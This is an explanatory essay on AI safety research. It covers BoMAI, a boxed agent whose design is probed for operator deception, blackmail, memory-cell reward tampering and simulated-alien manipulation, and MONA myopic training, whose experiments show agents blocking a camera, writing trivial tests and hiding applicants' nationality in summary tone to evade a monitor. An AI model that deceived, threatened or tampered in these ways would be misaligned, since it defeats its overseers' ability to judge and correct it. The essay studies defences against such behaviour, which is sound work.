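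Their other main performance result is that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. For any margin, however small, the agent's expected reward falls short of the mentor's by more than that margin in only finitely many episodes. Cohen and colleagues call this human-level intelligence. They suspect the agent would do far better, because no person comes close to learning everything their observations could teach them.

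Both results assume that the agent starts by giving some probability, however small, to the correct account of the world and of the mentor's behaviour. To be sure of including that account, the agent has to consider a vast range of possibilities and simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. No real computer could run such an algorithm. Cohen and colleagues offer it as a theoretical model and hope that designers of practical systems can later borrow its safety features.

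### Persuading the operator

The theorem about performance concerns reward, which depends on what the operator thinks of an answer before he leaves. The agent therefore has reason to be convincing, but to be correct only as far as the operator can tell the difference. The sealed room does not prevent deception, because the operator is part of the reward channel and is shut in with the agent. If honest work earns 0.6 per step and a clever fallacy earns 1, deceiving him yields 40 more units of reward over a 100-step episode.

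Cohen and colleagues reply that this sort of deception isn't dangerous, so people can learn from it and try again. Suppose the operator comes away with a convincing proposal that later turns out to be faulty. The team, which now understands the problem better, could examine a new proposal and then, in the next episode, ask the agent for the best argument that the proposal will fail. If the agent persuades them that it is bad, they will be better prepared to judge the next one.

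Wei Dai, a commenter on the forum thread, objected that the agent would also choose its criticisms by how good they sound. The team would then need criticisms of those criticisms, and would soon be searching an exponentially growing tree of arguments by hand. Cohen accepted that the search would be exponential, but he expected the operators to get better at dismissing bad reasoning. Paul Christiano, another commenter, worried that anyone relying on answers that merely look good would quickly fall behind people with less restricted AI advisers.

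Cohen and colleagues later proposed a variant that is close to Cohen's original idea for an oracle. At the end of each episode, the operator reads about a possible event and enters the probability, c, that he gives it. The agent scores log(c) if the event happens and log(1−c) if it doesn't. If he enters 0.9, for example, the agent scores −0.11 if the event happens and −2.30 if it doesn't. The agent therefore does best by telling him things that improve his predictions.

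The agent in this variant has no reason to rig the events, because it predicts them on the assumption that its own actions make no difference. It still needs the box because, as Cohen and colleagues note, it would otherwise have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with a better predictor. Even inside the box, it might not answer the question it was asked. Cohen remarked in the forum thread that such an oracle might respond to a question about curing cancer with a lesson in economics, if that improved the operator's predictions more.

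An operator persuaded by the agent could also do harm outside the room. Dai suggested that the agent might get the most reward by giving the operator a world view that made him generous to the AI, and that he might then want to spread this view. The spread could do lasting damage even though the agent would not have aimed at it. Cohen replied that most people with an unusual conviction are in no position to take over the world, and that the agent has no reason to help them do so. He also argued that outcomes as surprising as human extinction are unlikely unless something is optimising for them.

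This is a fair reason to think any single episode is unlikely to end in catastrophe. It is a less convincing defence of experimenting until the agent behaves well because, as Dai pointed out, repeatedly adjusting the design and trying again makes people more likely to come across a catastrophic form of persuasion.

### Threats

Cohen and colleagues are more concerned about blackmail than about deception. The agent could demand high reward and threaten to cause damage outside if the operator refuses. It would have no incentive to call off the threat, since it doesn't care what happens outside.

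They give two reasons for thinking this is not extremely dangerous. First, the agent can affect the outside world only through the operator. The operator can prevent the damage by doing nothing outside the room, so it is hard for the agent to threaten him credibly. Second, they think the agent's most credible threat is probably not one of existential catastrophe.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an operator who intends to do nothing for the agent might still act for it without knowing. If he can't tell which parts of a session are harmful, he has to discard all of it, including any useful work. An operator who badly needs the results might be unwilling to do that.

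### Work that fits in a room

The penalty for opening the door also applies when the operator has a good reason to leave. Dai gave the example of an operator who describes symptoms and asks whhe needs emergency treatment. If he does, an honest agent would lose all its remaining reward when he left for the hospital, so BoMAI would tell him no. In the 100-step episode, an agent that answered honestly after 10 steps would lose 54 units of reward. Cohen agreed that the design suits only tasks that an operator can convert into a reward without leaving.

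This rules out running a business or repairing a live website, and makes research awkward. Cohen suggested that a cancer researcher could ask BoMAI for a research proposal, test it outside, and return for another episode with what they learned. The test might take two years, but the agent would receive its reward before the researcher left, based on how promising the proposal looked.

Cohen also suggested replacing the operator's opinion with a measurement. A machine would read the agent's text as the recipe for a protein, make the protein, and set the reward according to how it behaved. Because the reward has to arrive before the door opens, the laboratory would need to be inside the sealed room, and the room would have to keep the protein from escaping as well as the information. Cohen noted that this example "invites renewed focus on the impermeability of the box".

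## Will the boxed agent learn that outside power is useless to it?

Cohen and colleagues point out that BoMAI's learned world-model might not match the causal diagram of the sealed room. If the model treats the current episode's reward as depending on later events outside the room, the agent has a reason to influence those events.

BoMAI considers many candidate world-models. Each starts with a prior weight, which expresses how plausible the model is before any evidence. After each episode, the agent multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to what happened. It then plans the next episode using only the model with the greatest weight, so its safety depends on which model that is.

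### What the operator typed and what the computer stored

When the operator gives a reward of 0.6, the computer stores the number in a memory cell. One world-model treats the operator's entry as the reward, and another treats the contents of the cell as the reward. As long as nobody alters the memory, both models predict every reward equally well, so the agent can't tell from ordinary experience which one is right.

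What the agent should do depends on whether its reward is the operator's entry or the memory cell that stores it. In the earlier 100-step example, where honest work earns 60, suppose the agent could persuade the operator to overwrite the stored rewards with 1s after he leaves. If the reward is the operator's entry, the agent gains nothing from this. If the reward is the memory cell, the episode's total rises from 60 to 100, so slipping the plan into an otherwise normal answer is worthwhile however unlikely it is to work.

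The penalty for opening the door also becomes a much weaker deterrent, because the operator could overwrite the zeros too. If he left after 40 steps, the computer would hold a total of 24. Under the memory-cell model, the agent would gain by getting him to leave at that point if tampering had more than about a 47 per cent chance of success.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that a causal diagram with good properties doesn't guarantee that an agent in the situation it describes will behave well. The memory cell is one example of the problem, which could also arise for a language model if its developers can revise scores after an episode. A commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* imagined an agent whose reward for episode 117 comes from a randomly chosen run of that episode. Such an agent might want people to create many more runs that end with high reward. Cohen replied that this has the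 same form as the memory-cell problem, since the operator would have to leave the room to start the extra runs.

### A prior that penalises memory

Evidence can't distinguish the two models, so the remedy has to come from their prior weights. Cohen and colleagues represent each world-model as a Turing machine, an abstract computer that follows fixed rules for reading and writing symbols on tapes. The machine reads the agent's actions from one tape and random bits from another, and writes its predicted observations and rewards on a third. It also has two work tapes for calculations, one with ℓ cells and one of unlimited length.

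The machine alternates between two phases:

- **Episode phase:** The machine reads actions and writes rewards, but it can't move along the unlimited tape. It has to do its calculations in the ℓ cells of the short one.
- **Between-episodes phase:** The machine can use the unlimited tape but can't write any observations or rewards. This phase ends when it reads the next action.

A model of the sealed room fits this arrangement well. The room has a limited number of possible configurations, so a limited memory can track it. The machine can treat the outside world as frozen until the episode ends, then use the unlimited tape to compute what the operator does outside and what he will be like when he returns.

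If Monday's rewards in the memory-cell model depend on what happens to the cell on Tuesday, the machine has to work out Tuesday's events before it can write Monday's rewards. It can't postpone that work until after the episode phase, so it should need more memory during that phase than it would for the room alone.

The prior weight of each model is proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of cells the model needs and β is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. With β at 0.5, needing 20 more cells reduces a model's prior weight by a factor of 2²⁰, or about one million. If two models are otherwise equally plausible and predict equally well, the ratio between their weights never changes. With β at 0.9, the same 20 cells reduce the weight by a factor of only about 8.

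The penalty applies only once, but evidence builds up with every episode. A model that gives 1 per cent more probability than a rival to what happens in each episode overcomes a millionfold penalty in about 1,400 episodes. The agent can therefore still come to prefer a model that needs a lot of memory, and an accurate model of a room with a person in it surely does.

### What the theorem guarantees

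By Cohen and colleagues' definition, a world-model models a feature of the real world if its predicted rewards have the same probabilities as that feature under every possible sequence of actions. The model is benign if the feature doesn't depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in the same episode. The number that the operator types before the door opens meets this condition, but the number in a memory cell a year later doesn't, because the agent could affect it through the operator.

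The safety result depends on the Space Requirements Assumption, which says that if a world-model is almost perfectly accurate about the consequences of the agent's actual behaviour but is not benign, it uses more memory during an episode than the true world-model does. "Almost perfectly accurate" means that for any event in the agent's entire future, the model's probability is within a small margin ε of the true one. So the assumption doesn't have to cover models whose small errors add up over many episodes.

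The Eventual Benignity theorem states that the probability that the agent uses only benign models from some episode onwards approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The proof combines the assumption with two other results.

Hutter proved in 2009 that if the true model has some prior weight, the most probable model eventually becomes almost perfectly accurate and stays so. Cohen and colleagues then show that the most probable model will probably end up using no more memory than the true one. They group all the models that need more memory into a single model with their combined weight. If the true model starts with more than c times that weight, the chance that the combined model outweighs it infinitely often is less than 1 in c. The designer can make c arbitrarily large by lowering β.

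Once both of these things have happened, the agent selects only benign models. Any model it selects is almost perfectly accurate, and by the assumption, a model that accurate which isn't benign needs more memory than the true model. The agent no longer selects models that need more memory than the true one. With c at 1,000, the agent therefore has at least a 99.9 per cent chance of eventually using only benign models.

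The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. Cohen and colleagues note that all results in computer science assume this, but it matters more than usual here. If somebody altered a stored reward, even by accident, and the agent learned from the altered record, the evidence would start to favour the memory-cell model.

### Does a larger world take more memory?

The Space Requirements Assumption seems plausible, since a model of the room and its surroundings must track more than a model of the room alone. Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence in OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated tasks with a public leaderboard. For each of ten tasks, they picked the agent with the smallest network among those that used neural networks and scored above the median. They measured a network's memory by the width of its widest hidden layer and a task's size by how many numbers describe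 its state.

Larger tasks generally had wider networks. For Pendulum, which has a state of three numbers, the width was 8. For two walking tasks with states of 24 numbers, the widths were 400 and 1,600.

This evidence only weakly supports the assumption, and Cohen and colleagues present it mainly to show that the idea is testable. The two walking tasks have states of the same size, yet one network is four times as wide as the other. Several of the agents also used methods such as DQN, which learn how valuable actions are without predicting what the environment will do next. A closer test would compare one environment with a larger one that contains it, but Cohen and colleagues found no such existing data.

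David Krueger, commenting on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, raised a difficulty that seems to apply here. The operator thinks about the outside world while deciding what to type, so a good model of the operator already has to represent some of what he expects to happen there. A model that also predicts the outside world might be able to reuse that representation. Cohen replied that the operator won't think of everything that matters outside, so some extra work would remain. His reply is reasonable, but the difference in memory could still be smaller than the size of the outside world implies.

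### What a small β costs

The assumption requires only that a dangerous model use more memory, and the difference could be a single cell. With β at 0.5, one extra cell only halves the model's weight, and a simpler program could offset that. This is why the theorem needs β to approach 0.

A smaller β makes the agent slower to learn. Suppose the true model needs 1,000 more cells than a crude model of the room, and the two are otherwise equally plausible. An observation provides one bit of evidence for the true model if that model gave it twice the probability that the crude model did. With β at 0.5, the agent needs 1,000 bits before it prefers the true model. With β at 0.1, it needs about 3,300.

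The proof could require a much smaller β. In a simplified example, suppose the true model's program receives 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of the total weight given to models with the same amount of memory. To be 99.9 per cent sure that the agent will eventually use only benign models, the designer would need a β of about 2⁻¹⁰¹⁰. The agent would then need about a million bits of evidence to overcome the 1,000-cell difference. A larger β might be safe in practice, but this proof wouldn't establish that.

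The limit on how often the agent calls on its human mentor also becomes less useful. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of the squared chances of a mentor episode is at most

η × (entropy of the prior) / (prior weight of the mentor's true policy × prior weight of the true world-model)

Here η is a constant that sets how readily the agent asks for help, and entropy measures the agent's initial uncertainty. If the true model uses 1,000 cells, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 multiplies this limit by a number with about 700 digits. The actual slowdown could be far smaller, because the formula gives only an upper limit.

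Cohen and Wei Dai discussed a similar trade-off in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, when BoMAI's prior still penalised computing time rather than memory. Cohen thought that an excessive penalty would make the agent useless but not dangerous, so designers could start with a severe penalty and gradually relax it. Dai replied that they could relax it too far without realising, and that they shouldn't use trial and error to find the limit if an error could be catastrophic. He also asked whether the agent would be intelligent enough to be useful before it became unsafe.

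### Before the agent becomes safe

The theorem doesn't specify how many episodes must pass before the agent uses only benign models. Dai asked for a concrete bound, but Cohen didn't have one. Dai added that a bound might be "only of academic interest" if a single bad episode could lead to disaster.

Cohen and colleagues offer informal reasons for optimism. They think that if an agent is very likely to become unambitious eventually, all the influences on it probably favor that outcome from the start. They expect it to learn early that it gets no more reward once the door opens, which the mentor could teach it by opening the door in some episodes. It should take the agent much longer to learn enough about the outside world to form elaborate plans there.

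This is a good argument against plans that depend on rewards arriving after the door opens, but it is less convincing about the memory cell. When the mentor opens the door, the agent sees the computer record zeros for the remaining steps, and the memory-cell model predicts those zeros too. Seeing them therefore doesn't rule out that somebody could overwrite them later.

Cohen also considered letting the mentor control many early episodes. In the version he was discussing, the agent would then be safe when it first took control, but might later be unsafe for a period. More mentor episodes would only delay that period. Cohen argued that the agent would have to be confused to be dangerous then, like a self-driving car that misreads the road, and he couldn't think of a plausible dangerous model that would be the most probable one. He didn't put much weight on this, since it had taken him months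 to notice the memory-cell problem.

Paul Christiano questioned whether a theorem about the limit needed the special treatment of memory. He argued that a bad model can lead the agent to tamper only if it predicts a different outcome from the true model. The bad model then loses weight when its prediction fails, so this kind of tampering can happen only finitely many times. Cohen answered that such a guarantee would rely on the agent trying dangerous things and learning from the results. He wanted the agent's predictions about tampering to become harmless without the agent ever testing them.

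Christiano replied that this aim goes beyond what the theorem establishes, and that many things similar to memory could cause the same problem. His objection identifies the result's main weakness. People need protection during the early episodes, but the theorem does not cover those episodes, and only informal arguments address them.

### Lookup tables and simulated aliens

Most of the other objections in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* concern the earlier penalty on computing time. Christiano pointed out that a world-model could avoid the penalty by calculating its predictions for the first N episodes in advance and storing them in a table, which would add very little to the length of its program. By his estimate, the penalty would have no effect until N exceeded a number from the Busy Beaver sequence, which grows faster than any sequence a computer can calculate. Cohen accepted that the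 early behaviour was strange and changed the prior.

Dai won the largest prize in the thread, $120, for a more exotic objection. Simulating real physics exactly might take so long that the agent prefers a faster model. One candidate is a simple imaginary universe in which intelligent aliens evolve. The aliens work out that somebody is using their universe to make predictions, and they predict the operator very accurately to gain the agent's trust. At some point they change a prediction so that BoMAI outputs text that manipulates the operator and gives the aliens influence over our world.

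Cohen argued that such a model would lose to one that used the aliens' prediction method directly, without the aliens or the later betrayal. The direct model would run faster, and he thought it would also be simpler. Dai disagreed that it would be simpler, because describing a universe that produces clever scientists might take fewer bits than writing out everything they would discover. Christiano agreed with Dai that the aliens would have an advantage.

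Cohen also thought it helped that BoMAI plans with only its most probable model. If the agent averaged over many models, groups of aliens that together held a fiftieth of the total weight might be able to take over. With a single model, a group could take over only if its own model were the most probable.

The theorem doesn't exclude aliens who cause trouble a finite number of times. Each false prediction reduces their model's weight, so they would eventually lose their influence, assuming people survived that long.

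Another commenter described a world-model that falsely predicts zero reward for every action except a few that serve some outside purpose. As long as those few earn at least as much as the mentor's best action, the agent has little reason to try the others and discover the error. Cohen replied that his assumptions ruled out the model if its predictions depended on the actions' outside effects, and that otherwise the model was benign.

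Penalising memory instead of time removes the incentive for lookup tables, because long calculations no longer count against a model. It may not resolve the other two objections. A world-model has unlimited memory between episodes, so it could perhaps simulate its aliens or choose its favoured actions then, and carry only a short set of instructions into the episode phase.

Simulating people in detail could also be an ethical problem. A commenter called cousin_it asked how the agent avoids running simulations that contain a lot of suffering. Cohen acknowledged that it doesn't, and said designers would have to add a way to avoid them.

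### The 2021 version

The original prior had a loophole, because a Turing machine can also store information in its internal states. A machine with about a million times as many states can remember as much as one with 20 extra cells, but the β^ℓ penalty would not count this as memory. In the 2021 version, Cohen and colleagues define the memory available during an episode as

Space = ℓ + log₂ S

where S is the number of internal states. Doubling the number of states now costs a model as much as adding one cell.

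The later paper also specifies the prior completely, whereas the earlier one left part of it open. A model's weight is proportional to β^Space / (S² N), where N is the number of possible machines with S states. Larger machines get little enough weight that the prior provably has finite entropy, which the result about the mentor requires. The paper still relies on the Space Requirements Assumption and supports it with the same evidence from OpenAI Gym.

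The new version is no more practical. Even with a perfect world-model, checking every possible plan to find the best one takes far too long. With only two possible actions at each step, a 100-step episode has about 10³⁰ sequences of actions. Cohen and colleagues compare their work to minimax, a method that plays games perfectly but is impractical, and that came before programs such as AlphaZero.

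In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen suggested replacing the exhaustive search with Monte Carlo tree search, which examines only a sample of possible plans. He warned that designers would have to check whether any such shortcut undermines the safety result. His main concern was that it could introduce "optimization daemons", parts of the system that pursue goals of their own.

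## Can short-sighted training prevent tampering and still give useful agents?

BoMAI needs a sealed room and more computing power than any real machine has. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) is a training method that needs no sealed room and works with ordinary AI systems, including language models. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, describe it in *MONA*. The method reinforces each action according to its immediate reward and an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. Later rewards don't affect how much the action is reinforced.

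The method is meant for agents whose strategies people can't follow. When an agent exploits its reward, developers usually notice and change the reward, but they can't do this if the exploit goes unnoticed. Farquhar and colleagues try to prevent the agent from learning such strategies. They use "reward hacking" for any unwanted behaviour that earns high reward, including both gaming and tampering. A hack is multi-step if it depends on at least two steps, none of which would have earned the reward by itself.

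### What each method reinforces

At step i of a task with T steps, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest expected value of

r(i) + γr(i+1) + γ²r(i+2) + … + γ^(T−i)r(T)

MONA favours the action with the highest value of

r(i) + A(i)

Here A(i) is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. This amounts to adding the approval to the reward and then setting γ to 0. The overseer can spend weeks researching an action's likely effects, or ask the agent to explain it, but she has to give her estimate before seeing the action's results.

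Suppose the tidying robot has two steps left in its day. It can sort the papers and then vacuum, or it can fetch a photograph of a clean floor and then hold it in front of the camera.

| First move | Reward now | Reward at the next step | Ordinary total (γ = 1) | Approval | MONA total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the papers | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Fetch the photograph | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

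Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens the robot's tendency to fetch the photograph, while MONA strengthens its tendency to sort the papers. The overseer gives little approval to fetching the photograph if she sees no particular reason why it would help, so she doesn't have to realise what the photograph is for.

This removes only the incentive to go looking for a photograph. If the robot already has one in its hand, holding it up earns 1 immediately, compared with 0.6 for vacuuming, so MONA would reinforce holding it up unless the overseer clearly disapproved. The robot might then use any photograph it happened to find.

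Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this with a causal influence diagram, the tool that Cohen and colleagues used for BoMAI. An agent that pursues MONA's objective has an incentive to control the immediate result of its action and the reward and approval for that action, but not any later state or reward. An agent with the ordinary objective has an incentive to control all the later states and rewards. The MONA agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about what it is doing now.

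### A camera that the agent can block

The experiment closest to reward tampering takes place in Camera Dropbox, a simulated world based on a 2015 example by Stuart Armstrong. The agent moves around a 4-by-4 grid that contains two boxes. There is a hole in the bottom left corner, and a camera in the bottom right corner monitors it. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and −0.01 for each step that doesn't push a box in.

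The designers want one box in the hole, and the episode ends as soon as the camera sees a box go in. But the agent can first block the camera's view with a box, so that the camera misses the delivery and the agent can push in both boxes before the 50-step limit. An honest delivery that takes six other steps earns 0.94. Blocking the camera and delivering both boxes would earn 1.80 even if it took 20 other steps.

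Farquhar and colleagues calculated the best policy for the designers' real goal, which gave a reward of 1 for the first box and a penalty of 1 for each further box. The approval for a move was the expected reward from following this policy afterwards. They added random noise to simulate an overseer with poorer judgement, and varied the agent's horizon from one step to the whole episode.

With accurate approval, the one-step agent delivered a single box as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. Without any approval, agents with very short horizons couldn't do the task, because pushing a box towards the hole brings no reward until the box drops in. When approval was noisy, agents needed a longer horizon to perform well. But even with a lot of noise, there was a horizon at which the agent performed well without blocking the camera.

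Farquhar and colleagues also tried a version with four partly transparent boxes, in which blocking the camera required one, two or three boxes. The more boxes it required, the longer the agent's horizon could be before it started tampering. This fits the earlier calculation that an agent needs a longer horizon to gain from a slower takeover. Designers of a real system won't know how many steps the quickest form of tampering takes, so Farquhar and colleagues advise a conservative estimate.

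The results described so far come from an exact calculation of the best actions, but Farquhar and colleagues also trained neural networks by trial and error. With ordinary training, two of three runs learned to block the camera, and the third earned much less reward. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final figures from the data they released. The ordinary agent tampered in 91.5 per cent of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent, while the MONA agent never tampered and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent.

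MONA might have succeeded only because its approval steered the agent away from ever trying to block the camera. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues started training from an agent that always blocked it. MONA removed the habit in about as many steps as it had needed to teach the task from scratch. This is good evidence that MONA changes what training reinforces as well as what the agent tries.

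The approval in these experiments came from a policy that already did the task perfectly, which real overseers wouldn't have. Heath replaced that policy with two simple learned classifiers, one estimating how likely a move was to belong to intended behaviour and the other how likely it was to belong to tampering. He used the difference between the two estimates as approval. His best agent never tampered, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9 per cent of episodes.

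Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most versions only once. He points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to tamper. His result therefore provides very little evidence about whether learned approval would remain safe in a competent agent.

### Language models that influence their own scores

The other two experiments use Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, in episodes of two steps. MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning use the same rewards and differ only in whether the second reward also reinforces the first action.

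In one experiment, the model reads a programming problem, writes ten tests for it, and then writes a program that must pass them. Another copy of Gemini scores the tests for being valid and correct, but doesn't check how well they cover the problem. The model therefore supplies part of its own reward channel. Farquhar and colleagues trained the model on 649 problems and held out 500 for evaluation. They told it to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to show any improvement.

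In ten runs with ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. For example, it could choose inputs that all had the same correct answer, so a program that always returned that answer would pass. It scored higher than the MONA model on its own tests, but lower on thorough tests that it hadn't written. The MONA model also tried easy tests during training, but didn't learn to rely on them.

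In the other experiment, the model summarises a loan application and then accepts or rejects it using only the summary. A monitor deducts reward if the summary mentions or hints at the applicant's nationality. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality predicts the rewarded decision perfectly, while comparing income with expenses predicts it 70 per cent of the time. The rewarded decision earns 1 and the other loses 1, so a model that doesn't use nationality can earn at most 0.4 on average (0.7 − 0.3).

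The MONA model scored roughly 0.4, while the model with ordinary training scored nearly perfectly. The monitor deducted almost nothing from either, although the ordinary model had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It praised a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 for her "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it warned about her "extremely low margin". Changing applicants' nationalities greatly reduced the ordinary model's score but did not affect the MONA model's.

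These experiments show that ordinary training can teach a language model to get around a monitor without anyone suggesting it. They are less informative about long tasks, because each episode has only two steps and the researchers built each setting around a hack they could measure. The MONA researchers explain in a discussion of their blog post that they tried more realistic settings but found it very hard to get ordinary multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models at the time.

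### When the overseer checks the outcome

If the overseer replaces her forecast with evidence of what works, training can reward unwanted strategies again. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loans. A frozen copy of the model made the decision from each summary, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The trained model soon learned again to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the frozen copy responded to tone. In the tidying example, an overseer who tried out the photograph plan and copied the recorded reward would raise her approval of the plan from 0.1 to 1.

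Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to decide on approval, starting with the safest.

| How the overseer decides | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts how she would finish the task herself | Rejects plans that she couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Rejects good plans that she doesn't understand |
| Relies on a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may count the gains from a hack as success |
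| Finishes the task herself in a simulator | The agent may nudge her into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| Uses the real outcome | Recreates ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second to be the right choice in many cases and used it in their main experiments. The third is risky even though nobody observes an outcome, because traders could notice the hidden nationality in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then unknowingly reinforce the hack.

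### Does far-sighted approval bring the incentive back?

Richard Ngo had already criticised this kind of training in *Arguments Against Myopic Training* (2020), which Farquhar and colleagues cite. He argued that an overseer who wants a competitive agent has to judge its actions by their long-term consequences. If gaining money or influence would help with a task, an overseer who forecasts well will approve of it, and training will reinforce it much as ordinary reinforcement learning would.

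Ngo also pointed out that any approval function has an equivalent ordinary reward function. If M is the overseer's total score for an action, the equivalent reward is

M(current action) − γ × M(best next action)

Suppose γ is 1 and the overseer scores sorting the papers at 0.8 and vacuuming, the best action to take next, at 0.6. Ordinary training with a reward of 0.2 for sorting would then favour the same choice. On this view, it isn't clear why the training needs to be myopic.

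This equivalence assumes that the agent can't influence its own training, and reward tampering breaks that assumption. Ngo accepted that if an agent can raise its recorded reward at certain steps, ordinary training teaches it to seek out those steps, while myopic training shouldn't do so systematically. He gave this difference little weight because he thought an agent was very unlikely to discover tampering by chance, so one that did tamper would already have wanted to. Agents in the camera grid did discover tampering by trial and error, though tampering with a real training system would be much harder.

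Ngo also argued that if overseers can notice an agent gaining power without permission, they can penalise that under ordinary training too. MONA's advantage is in the cases overseers don't notice. Somebody has to recognise the photograph trick to penalise it, but an overseer can withhold approval simply because she doesn't see the point of it. People who replied to Ngo made the related argument that a small error in an ordinary reward can give an agent a reason to seek power in general, whereas a small error in approval usually reinforces only the particular actions the overseer misjudged.

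His argument about manipulation is harder to answer. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to imagine the rest of the book. If she imagines it in enough detail, the propaganda may persuade her to approve of the opening. A vaguer forecast would protect her, but might not give her enough detail to judge a complicated piece of engineering.

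One of Farquhar and colleagues' own theorems supports part of Ngo's case. They prove that MONA produces an agent optimal for the original reward if the approval equals the future reward that the best possible policy would collect. They offer this as evidence that MONA can produce capable agents. But if the original reward favors tampering, the theorem also implies that approval based on a perfect forecast of recorded reward would teach the agent to tamper. MONA therefore needs overseers who can foresee what is useful without approving every action that leads to a high score.

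### Tampering that fits in one step

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that earn reward immediately. In the programming experiment, the model sometimes wrote a long list of if-else statements that matched each test input and returned the expected answer. This hack needs no preparation in the previous step. Farquhar and colleagues deducted reward for long programs, which removed the incentive for the hack in that case.

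*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) describes a similar pursuit of quick reward in a simulated boat race. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off an arrow tile to collect its reward, without going round the course. It earned an average of 9.43, while a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 that completed laps earned 24.07. Planning further ahead would have given GPT-5-mini a reason to stop doing this.

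In the blog post *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue that one-step hacks are easier to deal with. A single action gives the agent fewer ways to undermine the evaluation, and designers can choose steps small enough to limit the damage. The paper recommends the largest step that overseers can evaluate accurately.

This seems right for an agent that clicks one button at a time, but a step as long as a coding session would leave time to edit the test file. A safe step size, like a safe episode length, may shrink as agents become more capable.

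### What the agent loses

An agent trained with MONA will almost always earn less recorded reward than one trained to maximise the total. This is good when the extra reward would come from hacking, but MONA also discourages good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert players first took it for a blunder and later called it brilliant. An overseer who judged each move in advance would probably not have approved it.

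Ngo estimated that AlphaGo would have taken years or decades longer to develop if people had needed to understand the merits of its moves before training it to that level. MONA's defenders can reply that judging a plan is often easier than inventing one. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval correctly forecasts how well an expert would do after each action, an ideally trained MONA agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. The agent improves on the expert by choosing the best action at each step instead of copying what the expert would do.

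Approval doesn't have to be perfect for routine work. In the discussion of the blog post, one of the researchers considers an agent booking a restaurant table. A careless overseer might approve of clicking on "Menu", but she could then approve of going back and clicking on "Book". The agent would be somewhat inefficient but would still get the table. He also recommends letting the overseer see the immediate result of each action, which should prevent many of these mistakes.

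Designers can recover some performance by counting rewards over the next M steps during training and using approval for later steps. In the camera grid, longer horizons tended to improve performance but made tampering more common. A longer horizon can also lower the total reward. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead chooses the first path and ends with 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, chooses the second path and ends with −91.

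For the same reason, Farquhar and colleagues don't guarantee that a short horizon rules out long hacks. The first step of a hack might look good for some other reason, and the agent could then complete it once the reward is close enough. They consider this much less dangerous than deliberately planning a hack from the start.

In January 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of the time, because those systems rarely hacked their rewards in serious ways and better monitoring would be enough. They recommended it for more capable systems, or for cases where even a low rate of hidden failures would be unacceptable. They later said that the core team had moved on to other work and that they would like others to try more realistic tasks.

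### Long forecasts from short-sighted agents

People may want to ask a short-sighted agent about the distant future. Suppose a model pursues only reward that arrives within a month, and somebody asks it in August who will win an election in November. If the reward depends on how good the answer looks today, the model has an incentive to produce polished reasoning instead of its best forecast. *Recursive forecasting* (Arun, April 2026), a post based mostly on Alex Mallen's ideas, proposes a way around this.

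The developers ask a chain of questions, each of which can be answered within a month. In October, the model forecasts the election result. In September, it forecasts what it will say in October, and in August it forecasts what it will say in September. The developers score the October forecast against the election result and each earlier forecast against the one made a month later.

Suppose that in September there is a 60 per cent chance that October's polls will be good. The candidate would have an 80 per cent chance of winning after good polls and a 30 per cent chance after bad ones. The best September forecast is therefore 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60, which is also her actual chance of winning given what the model knows in September. If the model thinks in August that its September forecast is equally likely to be 0.60 or 0.40, its best August forecast is 0.50. If the polls are good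 and she wins, the scores are as follows.

| Date | Forecast | Scored against | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | 0.50 | 0.60, the September forecast | 0.01 |
| 7 September | 0.60 | 0.80, the October forecast | 0.04 |
| 7 October | 0.80 | 1, the result | 0.04 |

The model never has to care about anything more than a month away, yet it has a reason to make each forecast accurate. Temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, similarly trains each estimate towards the next one. Arun mainly wants to get a model to use an ability it already has, so he hopes the method would work fairly well even before any training, if developers explain the rules and the model believes them.

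The chain can also accumulate errors. If the real chance stays at 60 per cent and the model overestimates by five percentage points each time, it will forecast 65 per cent in October, 70 in September and 75 in August. Training on the differences should reduce this bias, since developers can measure the error in each forecast.

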